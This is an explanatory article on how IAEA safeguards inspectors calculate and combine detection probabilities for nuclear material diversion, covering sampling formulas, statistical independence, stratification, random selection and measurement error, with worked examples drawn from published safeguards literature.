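# How IAEA safeguards combine detection probabilities, and when the measures count as independent

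## What a detection probability means in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that States do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Their main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, under which States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA verify that promise.

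*Statistics applied to safeguards* (1993), a Los Alamos course text, says that safeguards became a statistical subject because measurement error is unavoidable and because cost and disruption usually limit inspectors to part of the inventory. Planners therefore express much of what safeguards can do as a detection probability, the chance that the checks would identify a given violation if it took place. This number is easiest to interpret for one check on one stock of material. Most plants have several checks, and how much they achieve together depends on whether they tend to miss the same violations.

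### What the IAEA verifies

Non-nuclear-weapon States in the NPT sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists what the agency looks for in such a State: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Diversion means the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use, whether for weapons or for unknown purposes. Detection probabilities are easiest to calculate for diversion, because inspectors can draw a sample from a list of declared material, but have no such list for secret plants.

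A State declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds, where and in what form, and plant operators keep the records that support the declaration. In its guidance to States, the IAEA calls these declarations the basis for its verification activities.

Material accountancy is bookkeeping based on measurements. The operator records what enters, leaves and changes form in a defined area, periodically takes a physical inventory, and compares the result with the books. The IAEA treats accountancy as its fundamental safeguards measure.

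During an inspection, IAEA staff compare records with reports and then check the material itself. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count fuel assemblies or containers, measure some of their properties, and compare the findings with the declared figures. Counting and simple measurements reveal missing items. Weighing and neutron counting can reveal that part of an item's material has been taken.

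Containment and surveillance (C/S) covers the time between inspectors' visits. Walls, containers, seals, cameras and monitors help show whether anyone has moved or reached the material, so inspectors don't have to measure it all again. A broken seal does not prove theft. According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors resolve such anomalies by verifying the material itself.

### What the probability refers to

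In safeguards, a detection probability is usually the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity (SQ). An SQ is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. These amounts allow for processing losses, so they are larger than the critical mass, the least material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

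Some critics think the IAEA's significant quantities are far too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) repeats an earlier argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut by a factor of about eight. If that is right, a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium is only limited reassurance, because a State would need only 1 kg, and a loss that small is much harder to detect. The objection concerns the amount of material for which the detection probability is calculated, not the method of calculation.

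The probability is also conditional. It is the chance that the checks would identify the diversion if the State diverted this amount. It does not give the chance that the State has diverted anything, or that an alarm is genuine. Those also depend on how common diversion is and on the false alarm probability α, the probability that a test signals missing material when none is missing.

The detection probability can differ greatly from the probability that an alarm indicates a diversion. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 hypothetical inventories involve a diversion, the detection probability is 90%, and the false alarm probability α is 5%. Inspections would then produce alarms for 90 of the 100 inventories with a diversion and 495 of the 9,900 without one. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, would indicate a real diversion. Of the 9,415 inventories without an alarm, 10 would involve a diversion.

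This is why inspectors follow up an alarm before anyone draws a conclusion from it. In an early-1980s account of its safeguards, the IAEA gave its false alarm target as under 5%. It said it used this figure only to calculate sample sizes, and that the real rate was far lower because follow-up removed the innocent cases. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as a typical setting.

The non-detection probability, β, is one minus the detection probability. If β = 0.1, the checks miss one in ten diversions of the specified kind.

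Detection by sampling takes two steps. The sample has to include at least one defective item, meaning one that holds less than its declared amount, and the measurement has to reveal the defect. The probabilities of these steps are called the selection probability and the identification probability. For example, if a store contains one emptied container, which has a 50% chance of being sampled and an 80% chance of being identified as empty when measured, the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

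The same division applies to events that leave traces for a limited time. Suppose evidence of a misused process line lasts about one month, and inspectors arrive on one random day in the year. Their chance of arriving in time is about one in twelve, and they must still notice the evidence. The detection probability therefore cannot exceed one in twelve, however good their instruments are, unless they visit more often or the evidence lasts longer.

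When inspectors plan a sample, they commonly choose a low, medium or high verification level, with desired detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. They then use a formula to calculate how many items to check for that level. According to the IAEA glossary, the detection probability they achieve can be lower than the desired one, because it also depends on how well the measurement method identifies a defect. For example, if a sample planned at the high level has a 90% chance of including the one defective item, and the instrument recognises that kind of defect 70% of the time, the achieved detection probability is 63%.

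### How the treaty language got its numbers

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for NPT safeguards agreements, states the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". It gives no figures for these phrases.

That work fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a group of technical experts who advise the IAEA. According to Cochran, SAGSI spent several years on the problem and identified four terms, explicit or implied, that needed a number: the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. In 1977 it submitted its estimates, which it described as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

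SAGSI tied timeliness to the conversion time, the time a well-prepared State would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA listed early values of seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and about a year for natural or low enriched uranium. The detection time was to be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, which the IAEA took to mean within a factor of one to three. The agency aimed for a detection probability of 90–95%.

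The IAEA wrote that these parameters cannot be derived from any physical or technical axiom and that policy enters into the choice. The US government sent its own proposal for quantities, detection probabilities and false alarm rates ahead of talks in Europe. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record, no formal study lay behind the proposal. The numbers rested mainly on input from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the administration regarded them only as desirable goals. A 90% target therefore reflects how much assurance governments and their advisers thought worthwhile, rather than a measurement of how much is enough.

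The time limit matters as much as the percentage. Cochran notes that the IAEA's later timeliness goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium was one month, longer than the seven to ten days the agency allowed for converting the metal into weapon parts. A State could therefore face a 90% chance of detection within a month but almost no chance of detection before it finished the parts. Cochran also thought that even the one-month goal was too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a weapon.

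Short detection times also conflicted with how plants operate. A full physical inventory at a processing plant requires the operator to stop the process and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than seven to ten days. The IAEA estimated that four such inventories a year was the practical maximum, and that most operators would resist more than one or two. It therefore also had to rely on partial inventories, seals, cameras and the continuous presence of inspectors.

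The 1977 figures did not resolve how to account for those other measures. The IAEA could calculate a detection probability for accountancy, but it had no satisfactory method for calculating how much containment and surveillance added. The IAEA wrote that it therefore had no method for calculating the overall detection probability at any plant that used both. Since most plants did, the 90–95% goal applied to only one component of the system, accountancy.

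### The rule for combining checks

Suppose for the moment that every check does have a known detection probability against the same violation. Call these p₁, p₂ and so on. The first check misses with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. If a miss by the first leaves the second check's chances unchanged, both miss with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The combined detection probability is whatever remains:

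P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.5, both checks miss in 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of cases, so P = 0.95.

The rule holds only if the misses are statistically independent given the same violation. Without that assumption, the individual probabilities still confine P to a range:

largest single p ≤ P ≤ the sum of all the p's, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1

The lower limit follows because adding a check cannot undo a detection that another check has made. The upper limit follows because the combined probability is greatest when the checks detect as few of the same cases as possible. It then equals the sum of their probabilities, or 1 if the sum is larger. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the limits are 0.9 and 1.

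The combined detection probability for two checks can also be written as P = p₁ + (1 − p₁)q, where q is the chance that the second check succeeds when the first has missed. If q is 0.5, the second check's ordinary success rate, the checks are independent and P is 0.95. If the second check detects only diversions that the first has already detected, q is 0 and the second check adds nothing. If it detects every diversion that the first one misses, q is 1 and so is P. Independence affects the calculation only through q, which cannot be determined by testing each check on its own.

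The weaker the checks, the more the answer leans on the assumption:

| Detection probabilities of the checks | Lower limit | If misses are independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| five checks of 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 |

If a plan includes one strong check, wrongly assuming that the checks are independent overstates the combined detection probability by at most a few percentage points. The error can be much larger when all the checks are weak. Five checks at the low level give a combined probability of 67% if they are independent, but the actual figure could be only 20% if they are not.

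The condition "given the same violation" matters because two checks can miss independently for each kind of violation but not across all kinds together. Suppose half of all diverters are clumsy and half are skilled. Two checks each detect a clumsy diversion with probability 0.9 and a skilled one with probability 0.1, and within each group their misses are independent. Averaged over both groups, each check has a detection probability of 0.5, so the product rule gives 0.75 for the pair. But the pair actually detects clumsy diversions with probability 0.99 and skilled ones with probability 0.19, which averages to 0.59. The product rule gives too high a figure because a miss by the first check is evidence that the diverter is skilled, which makes a second miss more likely. The rule is safe here only within a group, and a State planning a diversion would try to be in the skilled one.

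False alarms also accumulate. When no material is missing, five tests that each have a 1% false alarm probability have about a 4.9% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if their false alarms are independent. False alarms can be independent even when misses are not, and vice versa.

### Three meanings of independence

Safeguards documents use the word "independent" in more than one sense, but the product rule applies only to checks that are statistically independent. Two checks are statistically independent if, given the same violation, the outcome of one does not change the probability that the other succeeds.

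Functional independence concerns equipment. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA applied the term to dual C/S, in which two C/S devices cover the same material. The two devices must not be able to fail or be tampered with in the same way. Two different types of seal can qualify, as can a seal and a camera.

Institutional independence concerns who reaches the conclusion. The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, requires the agency to make "independent measurements and observations" while taking account of how effective the State's own accounting system is. The IAEA has compared its role to that of an objective international auditor. Like an auditor, it works from the State's records but should not have to accept them without checking.

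A spent fuel store might have two cameras of different makes, with the IAEA owning both and reviewing the images itself. That provides much of the institutional independence, but both cameras need the operator's lighting. If the lights go out, both lose their picture, so the second camera provides no backup. The failure need not go unnoticed, because the IAEA listed an interruption in facility lighting among the causes of a "not acceptable" surveillance result, which calls for follow-up.

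If a seal on the door replaces one camera, the pair comes much closer to functional independence, because the seal works without light and defeating it takes different skills from defeating a camera. Suppose the operator then declares that an empty transport flask will leave the store, and hides a fuel assembly inside it. The inspectors find that the door opened when the operator had declared it would, and the images show a flask leaving on schedule. Both devices could pass, because under the 2001 definition a C/S result is acceptable when the devices have worked as specified, show no tampering and confirm the operator's declarations. Even if each device had a 50% chance of revealing the removal of an assembly, averaged over the ways of removing one, multiplying their chances of missing it would be wrong. If the camera missed the removal, a false declaration becomes a likelier explanation,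 and the seal is then likely to miss it as well. The IAEA would also have relied on the operator's declaration for what the flask contained, whereas a radiation monitor at the exit could respond to the fuel itself.

Measurements can also be statistically independent without being institutionally independent. Two scales that belong to the operator may have unrelated errors, as long as those errors are honest mistakes, but inspectors who only copied the readings would have no institutional independence.

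Institutional independence is also a matter of degree in practice. The IAEA shares some equipment with States and operators, under written procedures meant to protect the independence of its conclusions. It also calculates an inspector's estimate of the material missing from a plant's balance, using its own measurements in place of the operator's declarations. For any group of items that inspectors did not measure, however, the estimate uses the operator's figure, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

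## Choosing which items to check

To check part of an inventory, inspectors divide the inventory into groups of similar items, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The sample's detection probability is fairly easy to calculate because the inspectors themselves create the randomness that the calculation requires.

In attribute sampling, inspectors classify each item as acceptable or defective. The IAEA (1982) wrote in a technical manual on statistics that the test could be as simple as tipping a container to check that its weight is roughly right. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) write in *The effectiveness of sampling plans* that the agency's current plans are still based on item-by-item tests.

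Under the manual's rule, one defect in the sample counts as detection. This keeps samples small, because inspectors need to find only one of the containers a State has emptied. Like any other alarm, the defect still needs follow-up. The IAEA listed possible responses, including checking the whole stratum and letting the operator correct its records before another inspection, but thought inspectors would most likely calculate how much the defects changed the material balance. For planning, though, it treated every false entry as deliberate and assumed the State would choose the entries hardest to find.

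### Deriving the sample size

Suppose a stratum contains N items that each hold x kg of nuclear material, and inspectors want to detect the removal of M kg, usually one SQ. If inspectors can reliably recognise an empty container, a State does best to empty containers completely, because that leaves the fewest defects to find. It must empty at least D = M/x containers, rounded up to a whole number. D here is a count of items, not the D statistic, which measures differences between operators' and inspectors' figures.

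Inspectors draw n items without replacement, meaning that they never draw the same item twice. To find the probability that they miss all D defects, take the defects one at a time. The first lies outside the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − 1 items remain, of which N − n − 1 are outside the sample, so the second defect is also outside with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing through all D defects gives the exact non-detection probability, known as the hypergeometric probability of drawing no defects:

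β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

This equation is awkward to solve for n. The factors are nearly equal when D is small compared with N − n, so each can be replaced by the first one, which is 1 − n/N:

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

Taking the D-th root and rearranging gives the IAEA's formula, with the result rounded up:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Every later factor in the exact product is smaller than the first, so the approximation overstates the chance of a miss. The formula therefore gives a sample that is either the right size or slightly too large.

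Take a stratum of 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and a goal of 8 kg. A State would have to empty four containers, so D = 4. For a 90% detection probability, β is 0.1 and its fourth root is about 0.562. The formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.562), or about 87.5, so inspectors check 88 containers. The exact probability that they miss all four is:

(112 × 111 × 110 × 109)/(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.096

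The actual detection probability is therefore about 90.4%, provided that inspectors recognise every empty container they check. The same calculation for the IAEA's other two verification levels gives:

| Desired detection probability | Sample from the formula | Exact detection probability | Smallest sufficient sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 90.4% | 87 |
| 50% | 32 | 50.5% | 32 |
| 20% | 11 | 20.4% | 11 |

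The high detection probability requires eight times as many checks as the low one. Being certain of finding an empty container would require 197 checks, because any smaller sample could miss all four.

A larger store also needs a larger sample, because the inspector is looking for a fixed number of defects among more items. With 400 containers of 2 kg, a State would still have to empty only four, and inspectors would need 176 checks for the same 90% detection probability. Opinion polls estimate a share of the population instead, so a sample of fixed size works about as well for a large country as for a small one. When the items are small compared with the goal amount, the sample size approaches ln(1/β) times the number of goal amounts in the stratum. At 90%, that is about 2.3 checks for every SQ in stock.

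The cost makes it important to decide where a high detection probability is worth having. It is worth having for spent fuel bound for dry storage, because inspectors can't easily measure the fuel again once it is in casks. According to Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, the IAEA requires a sampling plan with a high detection probability before nuclear material becomes difficult to access.

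### Exact and approximate sample sizes

In the plutonium example, the approximation adds one unnecessary check at the 90% level and none at the other two. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in all the cases relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation gave either the same sample size as the IAEA formula or up to three items fewer. They considered the exact method slightly more complicated but practical, and attractive where each sample is expensive.

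The approximation is less accurate when someone uses it in reverse, to find the detection probability of a sample that inspectors have already taken. If four of ten containers are empty and inspectors check five, the approximate formula gives a detection probability of about 94%, while the exact figure is about 98%. The IAEA's manual contains a closer approximation for such cases:

n = ½(1 − β^(1/D))(2N − D + 1)

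For the 200 containers, this gives 87 at the 90% level, which agrees with the exact calculation.

*Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (Wendelberger, 2022) showed that approximations used in audits of the US Department of Energy's own nuclear material could make a sample either larger than necessary or too small for the reliability that auditors claimed. Those audits start from a minimum share of defective items rather than an amount of missing material.

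A percentage of a stock is not always a whole number of items. For example, 3% of 250 items is 7.5. Wendelberger's exact method then combines the results for the whole numbers on either side, here seven and eight.

### Combining strata

A State does not have to take all its material from one stratum. If it took only half of the goal amount from the 200 containers, it would need to empty only two, and the sample of 88 would detect this with a probability of about 69%. That is well below 90%, but the State must take the other half from somewhere else, where inspectors are also drawing a sample.

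Suppose inspectors use the same goal M and the same β in every stratum. Before rounding, the formula sets the sample so that 1 − n/N = β^(x/M). If the State takes a share s of the goal amount from a stratum, it must empty sM/x items there. The probability that inspectors miss them all is approximately:

(β^(x/M))^(sM/x) = β^s

If the draws in different strata are independent, these non-detection probabilities multiply. The shares add up to one, so the product is β no matter how the State divides the diversion among the strata.

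For example, suppose the site also has 500 containers with 0.5 kg of plutonium each. The formula requires checking 68 of them. If the State takes 4 kg from each stratum, it empties two large containers and eight small ones. Each stratum's sample has a probability of about 0.31 of missing all the emptied containers. The probability that both samples miss is about 0.31 × 0.31, or just under 0.1, so the detection probability for the site is back above 90%.

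The IAEA tested the rule on a low enriched uranium fuel plant with seven strata, a goal of 1,500 kg of uranium and β = 0.05. The plan required 994 checks among 67,730 items. The agency then calculated the chance that all the samples would miss the diversion for three ways of splitting it among the strata. In one, the State took 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and the rest from three others. The sample from each of the two largest strata had a 30% chance of missing the diversion there, but the chance that all the samples missed was 4.43%. The other two splits gave 4.94% and 4.30%. All three were below 5% because the IAEA had rounded the sample sizes up.

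Game theory leads to nearly the same plan. In the manual's version, the State chooses which items to falsify so as to maximise its chance of escaping detection, and inspectors choose sample sizes that minimise this maximum. For the two largest strata of the uranium plant, this gives 479 and 477 checks, compared with 470 and 475 from the ordinary formula. A State therefore gains little from knowing the sample sizes, as long as it doesn't know which items inspectors will draw. The two methods agree less well when a few large items make up the goal amount. For the 200 plutonium containers, the manual's simplified game-theoretic formula gives 116 checks, compared with 88 from the ordinary formula.

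Rounding D up can also lower the detection probability when items are large. The 1982 manual used M/x without rounding, while the IAEA's 2022 glossary rounds it up to a whole number in each stratum. Suppose the goal is 8 kg, and one stratum has 5 kg containers while another has 3 kg containers. The rounded values of D are 2 and 3. A State that takes one container from each stratum has the full 8 kg, but it has taken only half of D in the first stratum and a third of D in the second. With β set at 0.1, the combined non-detection probability is 0.1^(5/6), or about 0.147, so the detection probability is about 85% instead of 90%. Without rounding, the plan would require more checks and the detection probability would be 90%. The shortfall becomes negligible when each item holds only a small part of the goal amount.

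### Items that hold different amounts

The formula treats every item in a stratum as if it held the average amount x. Jaech and Donoho, who both worked at the IAEA, wrote in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989) that this assumption is generally wrong to some extent. A State can exploit the variation by choosing the fullest containers, so that it has to empty fewer of them.

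Suppose that half of the 200 containers hold 3 kg of plutonium and half hold 1 kg. The average is still 2 kg, so the formula gives D = 4 and a sample of 88. But a State can obtain 9 kg from three of the 3 kg containers. The probability that the sample includes at least one of those three is about 83%, rather than 90%.

Inspectors can correct this by sampling the two kinds of container as separate strata. With M/x left unrounded, the formula gives 58 checks of the fuller containers and 26 of the others. The detection probability is then at least 90% for every combination that yields 8 kg. The total of 84 checks is four fewer than in the plan that treated all the containers as equal, because a larger share of the checks goes to the containers that a State would prefer to empty.

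This works well when masses fall into a few clear groups, the simplest pattern that Jaech and Donoho examined. They then considered more general variation, with no obvious dividing line, and derived adjusted sample sizes for a specific diversion strategy. The adjustments depend on both the average mass and the scatter around it.

Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, modelled each item's mass as a random variable and assumed that the operator would empty as few items as possible to obtain one SQ. The number of emptied items is then uncertain, and so is the sample size needed to find one of them. They therefore assessed a plan by its expected sample size, which measures inspection effort, and its expected selection probability, which measures effectiveness. This average probability can hide some risk, because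 a State that knows the mass of each container can wait for a set of masses that makes selection less likely.

### Keeping the selection random

Inspectors can get the independence that the product rule requires by drawing a separate random sample in each stratum. However skillfully the State chooses containers, the draws remain independent as long as it cannot predict them. Random selection does not protect against measurement problems, such as a trick that makes empty containers look full to the instruments in every stratum.

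Two random samples are not necessarily independent. Suppose a site has two stores like the one in the example, each with 200 numbered containers, and inspectors check 88 in each. A State takes 4 kg from each store by emptying two containers. If the inspectors draw a separate random sample for each store, the detection probability is about 90%. If they use the same list of random numbers in both stores, and the State knows this, it can empty containers 17 and 53 in each, even without knowing which numbers are on the list. The inspectors then find the defects in both stores or in neither, and the detection probability falls to about 69%.

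Using an old list for a later inspection is even worse, because the State may have seen which containers the inspectors checked and can avoid falsifying those. The IAEA told inspectors not to reuse a set of computer-generated numbers at the same facility. It also warned them not to rely on their own ability to choose at random, and not to check only the items that were easy to reach, since a State would then falsify the others.

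Systematic selection, such as taking every fifth item (the example in the IAEA's glossary), is convenient but easier to exploit than random selection. If inspectors choose the starting point at random, each of the 200 containers still has a 20% chance of selection. But a State could empty containers 3, 8, 13 and 18, which are either all in the sample or all outside it. The detection probability is then only 20%, compared with about 59% for a random sample of 40 containers. If the State knows the starting point, it can reduce the probability to zero.

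Packaging can have a similar effect. Suppose the 200 items are in 20 baskets of ten, and inspectors choose nine baskets at random and check everything in them. Checking 90 items drawn individually would give a detection probability of about 91%. But if the State takes all four items from one basket, the probability is only 45%, the chance that inspectors choose that basket. The IAEA has separate two-stage sampling plans for items in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets.

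For items stacked in rows, the 1982 manual offered an alternative to checking items at a fixed interval. A computer printed a sequence of random gaps, so an inspector might skip two items, check one, skip twelve and check another. The inspector could still work along the rows in order, but the operator could not predict from earlier checks which item would come next.

Random-looking numbers can also contain a pattern that a State could use. The manual described how to generate such numbers on a pocket calculator, using the example of 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, a fuel material containing plutonium and uranium. The inspector starts with a three-digit decimal, multiplies it by 997, keeps the fractional part and halves it to get a container number. Repeating these steps produces the rest of the sample.

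Every container number in that example is odd. Multiplying by 997 never changes the three-digit number's remainder when divided by 4, because 997 itself leaves a remainder of 1. The list is therefore entirely odd or entirely even, depending on the starting number. The plan called for 48 checks and a detection probability of 95%. But a State that understood the method could empty 22 even-numbered containers, enough for 8 kg of plutonium, and have about a 50% chance of escaping detection without knowing the starting number.

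## Measurement errors and partly falsified items

The plan to check 88 of the 200 plutonium containers assumed that a State would empty four of them completely. The State could instead get the same 8 kg by taking 0.4 kg from each of 20 containers. The sample would almost certainly include several of those containers, but each would still hold 80% of its declared plutonium, and a simple detector might not detect the loss.

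### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA classifies defects by how much material is missing. An item with a gross defect is missing all or most of its declared material. An item with a partial defect still contains some fraction of the material, and one with a bias defect is missing only a small fraction. The glossary gives no percentages for these levels.

For gross defects, inspectors need only a quick check that the material is there. Spent fuel in a storage pond gives off a glow called Cerenkov light. A study of such ponds by Krieger and colleagues describes two devices that form an image of this light, both of which the IAEA approved for gross defect checks. To find partial defects, inspectors need an instrument that estimates the amount of material, for example from the radiation an item emits. To find bias defects, they typically weigh the item and send a small sample of its contents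 for chemical analysis, which takes much more time and effort.

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 600 cylinders of natural uranium at an enrichment plant, using synthetic figures that are representative of real calculations. Inspectors measure 40 cylinders with a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 15%, 20 with a 5% method and four with a 0.2% method. These calculations assume that errors follow the normal distribution, in which case about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

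### How large a defect an instrument can identify

Every reading differs a little from the declared value, so inspectors need a threshold for raising an alarm. According to Bevill and colleagues, the IAEA treats an item as defective if its measured value is more than three standard deviations below the declared value. An intact item then has about a 0.13% chance of causing a false alarm.

Let δ be the instrument's standard deviation as a fraction of the amount measured, and d the fraction of the declared material that is missing. Readings of the defective item centre on 1 − d times the declared amount, with a standard deviation of (1 − d)δ. The identification probability is therefore:

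P = Φ((d − 3δ)/((1 − d)δ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies no more than z standard deviations above its mean. If the missing fraction is exactly 3δ, P is 50%. The three methods from the uranium example give these identification probabilities:

| Material missing from the item | 15% method | 5% method | 0.2% method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
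| 50% | 75% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 13% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 98% |

Inspectors combine these figures with the chance of selection to obtain a detection probability. If they measure n of N items and the State has falsified r of them, the probability that a given falsified item is both selected and identified is about nP/N. If the errors on different items are independent, the probability of missing all r falsified items is about (1 − nP/N)^r.

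Suppose inspectors check 88 of the 200 plutonium containers with the 15% method only. The State takes 8 kg in total, in equal amounts from each container it chooses:

| Containers falsified | Missing from each | Identification probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 kg (100%) | 100% | 90% |
| 8 | 1 kg (50%) | 75% | 96% |
| 12 | 0.67 kg (33%) | 12% | 48% |
| 20 | 0.4 kg (20%) | 1.9% | 15% |
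| 50 | 0.16 kg (8%) | 0.4% | 8% |

Halving eight containers is riskier for the State than emptying four, because the sample is likely to include more of them and the instrument still detects most of them. If the State spreads the removal over still more containers, the defects become too small for the instrument to detect and the detection probability falls sharply. Because the probability can rise and then fall, Bevill and colleagues calculate it for many values of r and report the lowest. They assume that the State removes the same amount from every falsified item. The simulations in *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* test this assumption.

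### Yes/no tests and pooled measurements

An attributes test gives only a yes or no result, such as whether an item emits radiation within the expected range. The IAEA notes that planners often assume such tests are error-free to simplify the calculations.

A variables test measures a quantity on a continuous scale. Inspectors can use the reading for a yes/no decision by comparing it with the three-standard-deviation threshold. The IAEA calls this using the test in attribute mode. This discards information, because an item that appears short by 2.9 standard deviations passes just like an item with no apparent shortage.

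In variable mode, inspectors keep the sizes of the differences and analyse them together. Suppose ten items each appear short by 2.5 standard deviations. All ten pass the yes/no test. But if their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is only about a third of that for one reading, so the average shortage is nearly eight of its own standard deviations from zero. Measurement error alone would almost never produce a shortage that large.

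### Dividing one sample among several instruments

Accurate measurements are too expensive to use on every sampled item, but simple checks alone are very unlikely to detect partial defects. The IAEA therefore uses a nested sampling plan, which divides the total sample among two or three methods and uses as few of the most precise measurements as possible.

The IAEA's 1982 manual shows how to choose the numbers. It assumes that the simple instrument identifies every item missing more than a fraction γ of its material, and no item missing less. A State that wants to escape this instrument must therefore take slightly less than γx from each item, where x is the amount an item holds. That forces it to falsify more items, which makes them easier to find by sampling. The ordinary sample-size formula, with γx in place of x, gives the number of accurate measurements:

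n = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

The manual suggests that γ might be 0.5 for the test of tipping a container. For an instrument with a numerical reading, it sets γ at about four standard deviations, so an instrument with a standard deviation of 5% has a γ of 0.2. In the plutonium store, a State has to falsify at least 20 containers to avoid detection by that instrument, and the formula gives 22 as the number of accurate measurements.

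Inspectors can thus check 66 containers with the simple instrument and 22 with the accurate one. An accurate measurement also reveals an empty container, so all 88 checks can detect gross defects. The State gains almost nothing by emptying some containers and taking a little from others, for the same reason that dividing a diversion among strata barely helps it.

In the manual's uranium fuel plant, the stratum that needs 470 simple checks needs only 96 accurate measurements. For the 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, the formula gives three accurate measurements. The manual recommends three as a practical minimum for any stratum, because one comparison gives inspectors little information for their other statistical tests.

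Real instruments have no sharp limit like γ. With the alarm threshold at three standard deviations, the 5% instrument identifies an item missing 20% of its material about 89% of the time, and an item missing 15% half the time. The manual treats the chance of identifying anything below γ as zero, so that the plan errs towards too many accurate measurements. The plan can still miss removals that are small even for the accurate instrument.

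### Errors that all the measurements share

Averaging many readings helps inspectors detect small removals because random error varies from one reading to the next, so positive and negative errors tend to cancel. The benefit is limited because averaging doesn't reduce systematic error, which stays the same over a series of readings. For example, a miscalibrated scale that reads 0.5% high will do so for every container, however many the inspectors weigh.

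The IAEA's glossary distinguishes short-term systematic error, which might last for one calibration or inspection period, from long-term systematic error, or bias. Inspectors can estimate both types by measuring standards of known content, then correct for them. However, the estimates have their own error, and some bias remains.

Suppose inspectors measure n items in one period with random standard deviation σR and systematic standard deviation σS. The average of the n random errors has variance σR²/n, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The systematic error is the same in every reading, so averaging leaves its variance unchanged. The standard deviation of the mean is therefore:

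√(σR²/n + σS²)

With 25 items, a random standard deviation of 1% and a systematic one of 0.5%, the standard deviation of the average is √(1²/25 + 0.5²), or about 0.54%. If inspectors wrongly treated all the error as independent, they would calculate √((1² + 0.5²)/25), or about 0.22%, and overestimate the accuracy of their average by more than a factor of two. With 100 items the correct figure is still 0.51%, and it can never fall below 0.5%. According to the 1982 manual, systematic error can make a desired detection probability unattainable with any sample size.

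In this example, the errors of any two readings have a correlation of only σS²/(σR² + σS²) = 0.2. But each error is correlated with 24 others, so the variance of the average is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Shared error also affects tests that examine items one at a time. Suppose a State takes 2% of the plutonium from each of the 200 containers, which again yields 8 kg. Inspectors measure 25 of them, and the 1% and 0.5% figures describe the errors in the differences between operator and inspector measurements. Each difference has a total standard deviation of 1.12%, so an alarm threshold of three standard deviations is 3.35%. Each measured container then has about an 11% chance of causing an alarm. The product rule gives a 95% chance of at least one alarm, but shared error reduces the actual chance to about 80%.

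The gap comes from inspections in which the instrument happens to read high. If it reads 1% high, each container appears to be missing about 1% instead of 2%. The chance of an alarm for any one container falls to about 0.9%, so all 25 pass 79% of the time. The same error affects all 25 measurements, so an error that hides one removal also makes the others harder to detect.

Inspectors can weaken the dependence by using more than one instrument. If they divide the 25 containers between two instruments whose systematic errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.54% to about 0.41%. Measuring thousands more containers with the first instrument would reduce it less. But calibrating both instruments against the same faulty standard would bring back a shared error.

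The IAEA's calculations have not always included this effect. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016) write in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* that item-by-item calculations had until then assumed purely random errors. They introduced a formula that also includes the shared systematic component. The formula Bevill and colleagues published in 2021 again assumes purely random errors.

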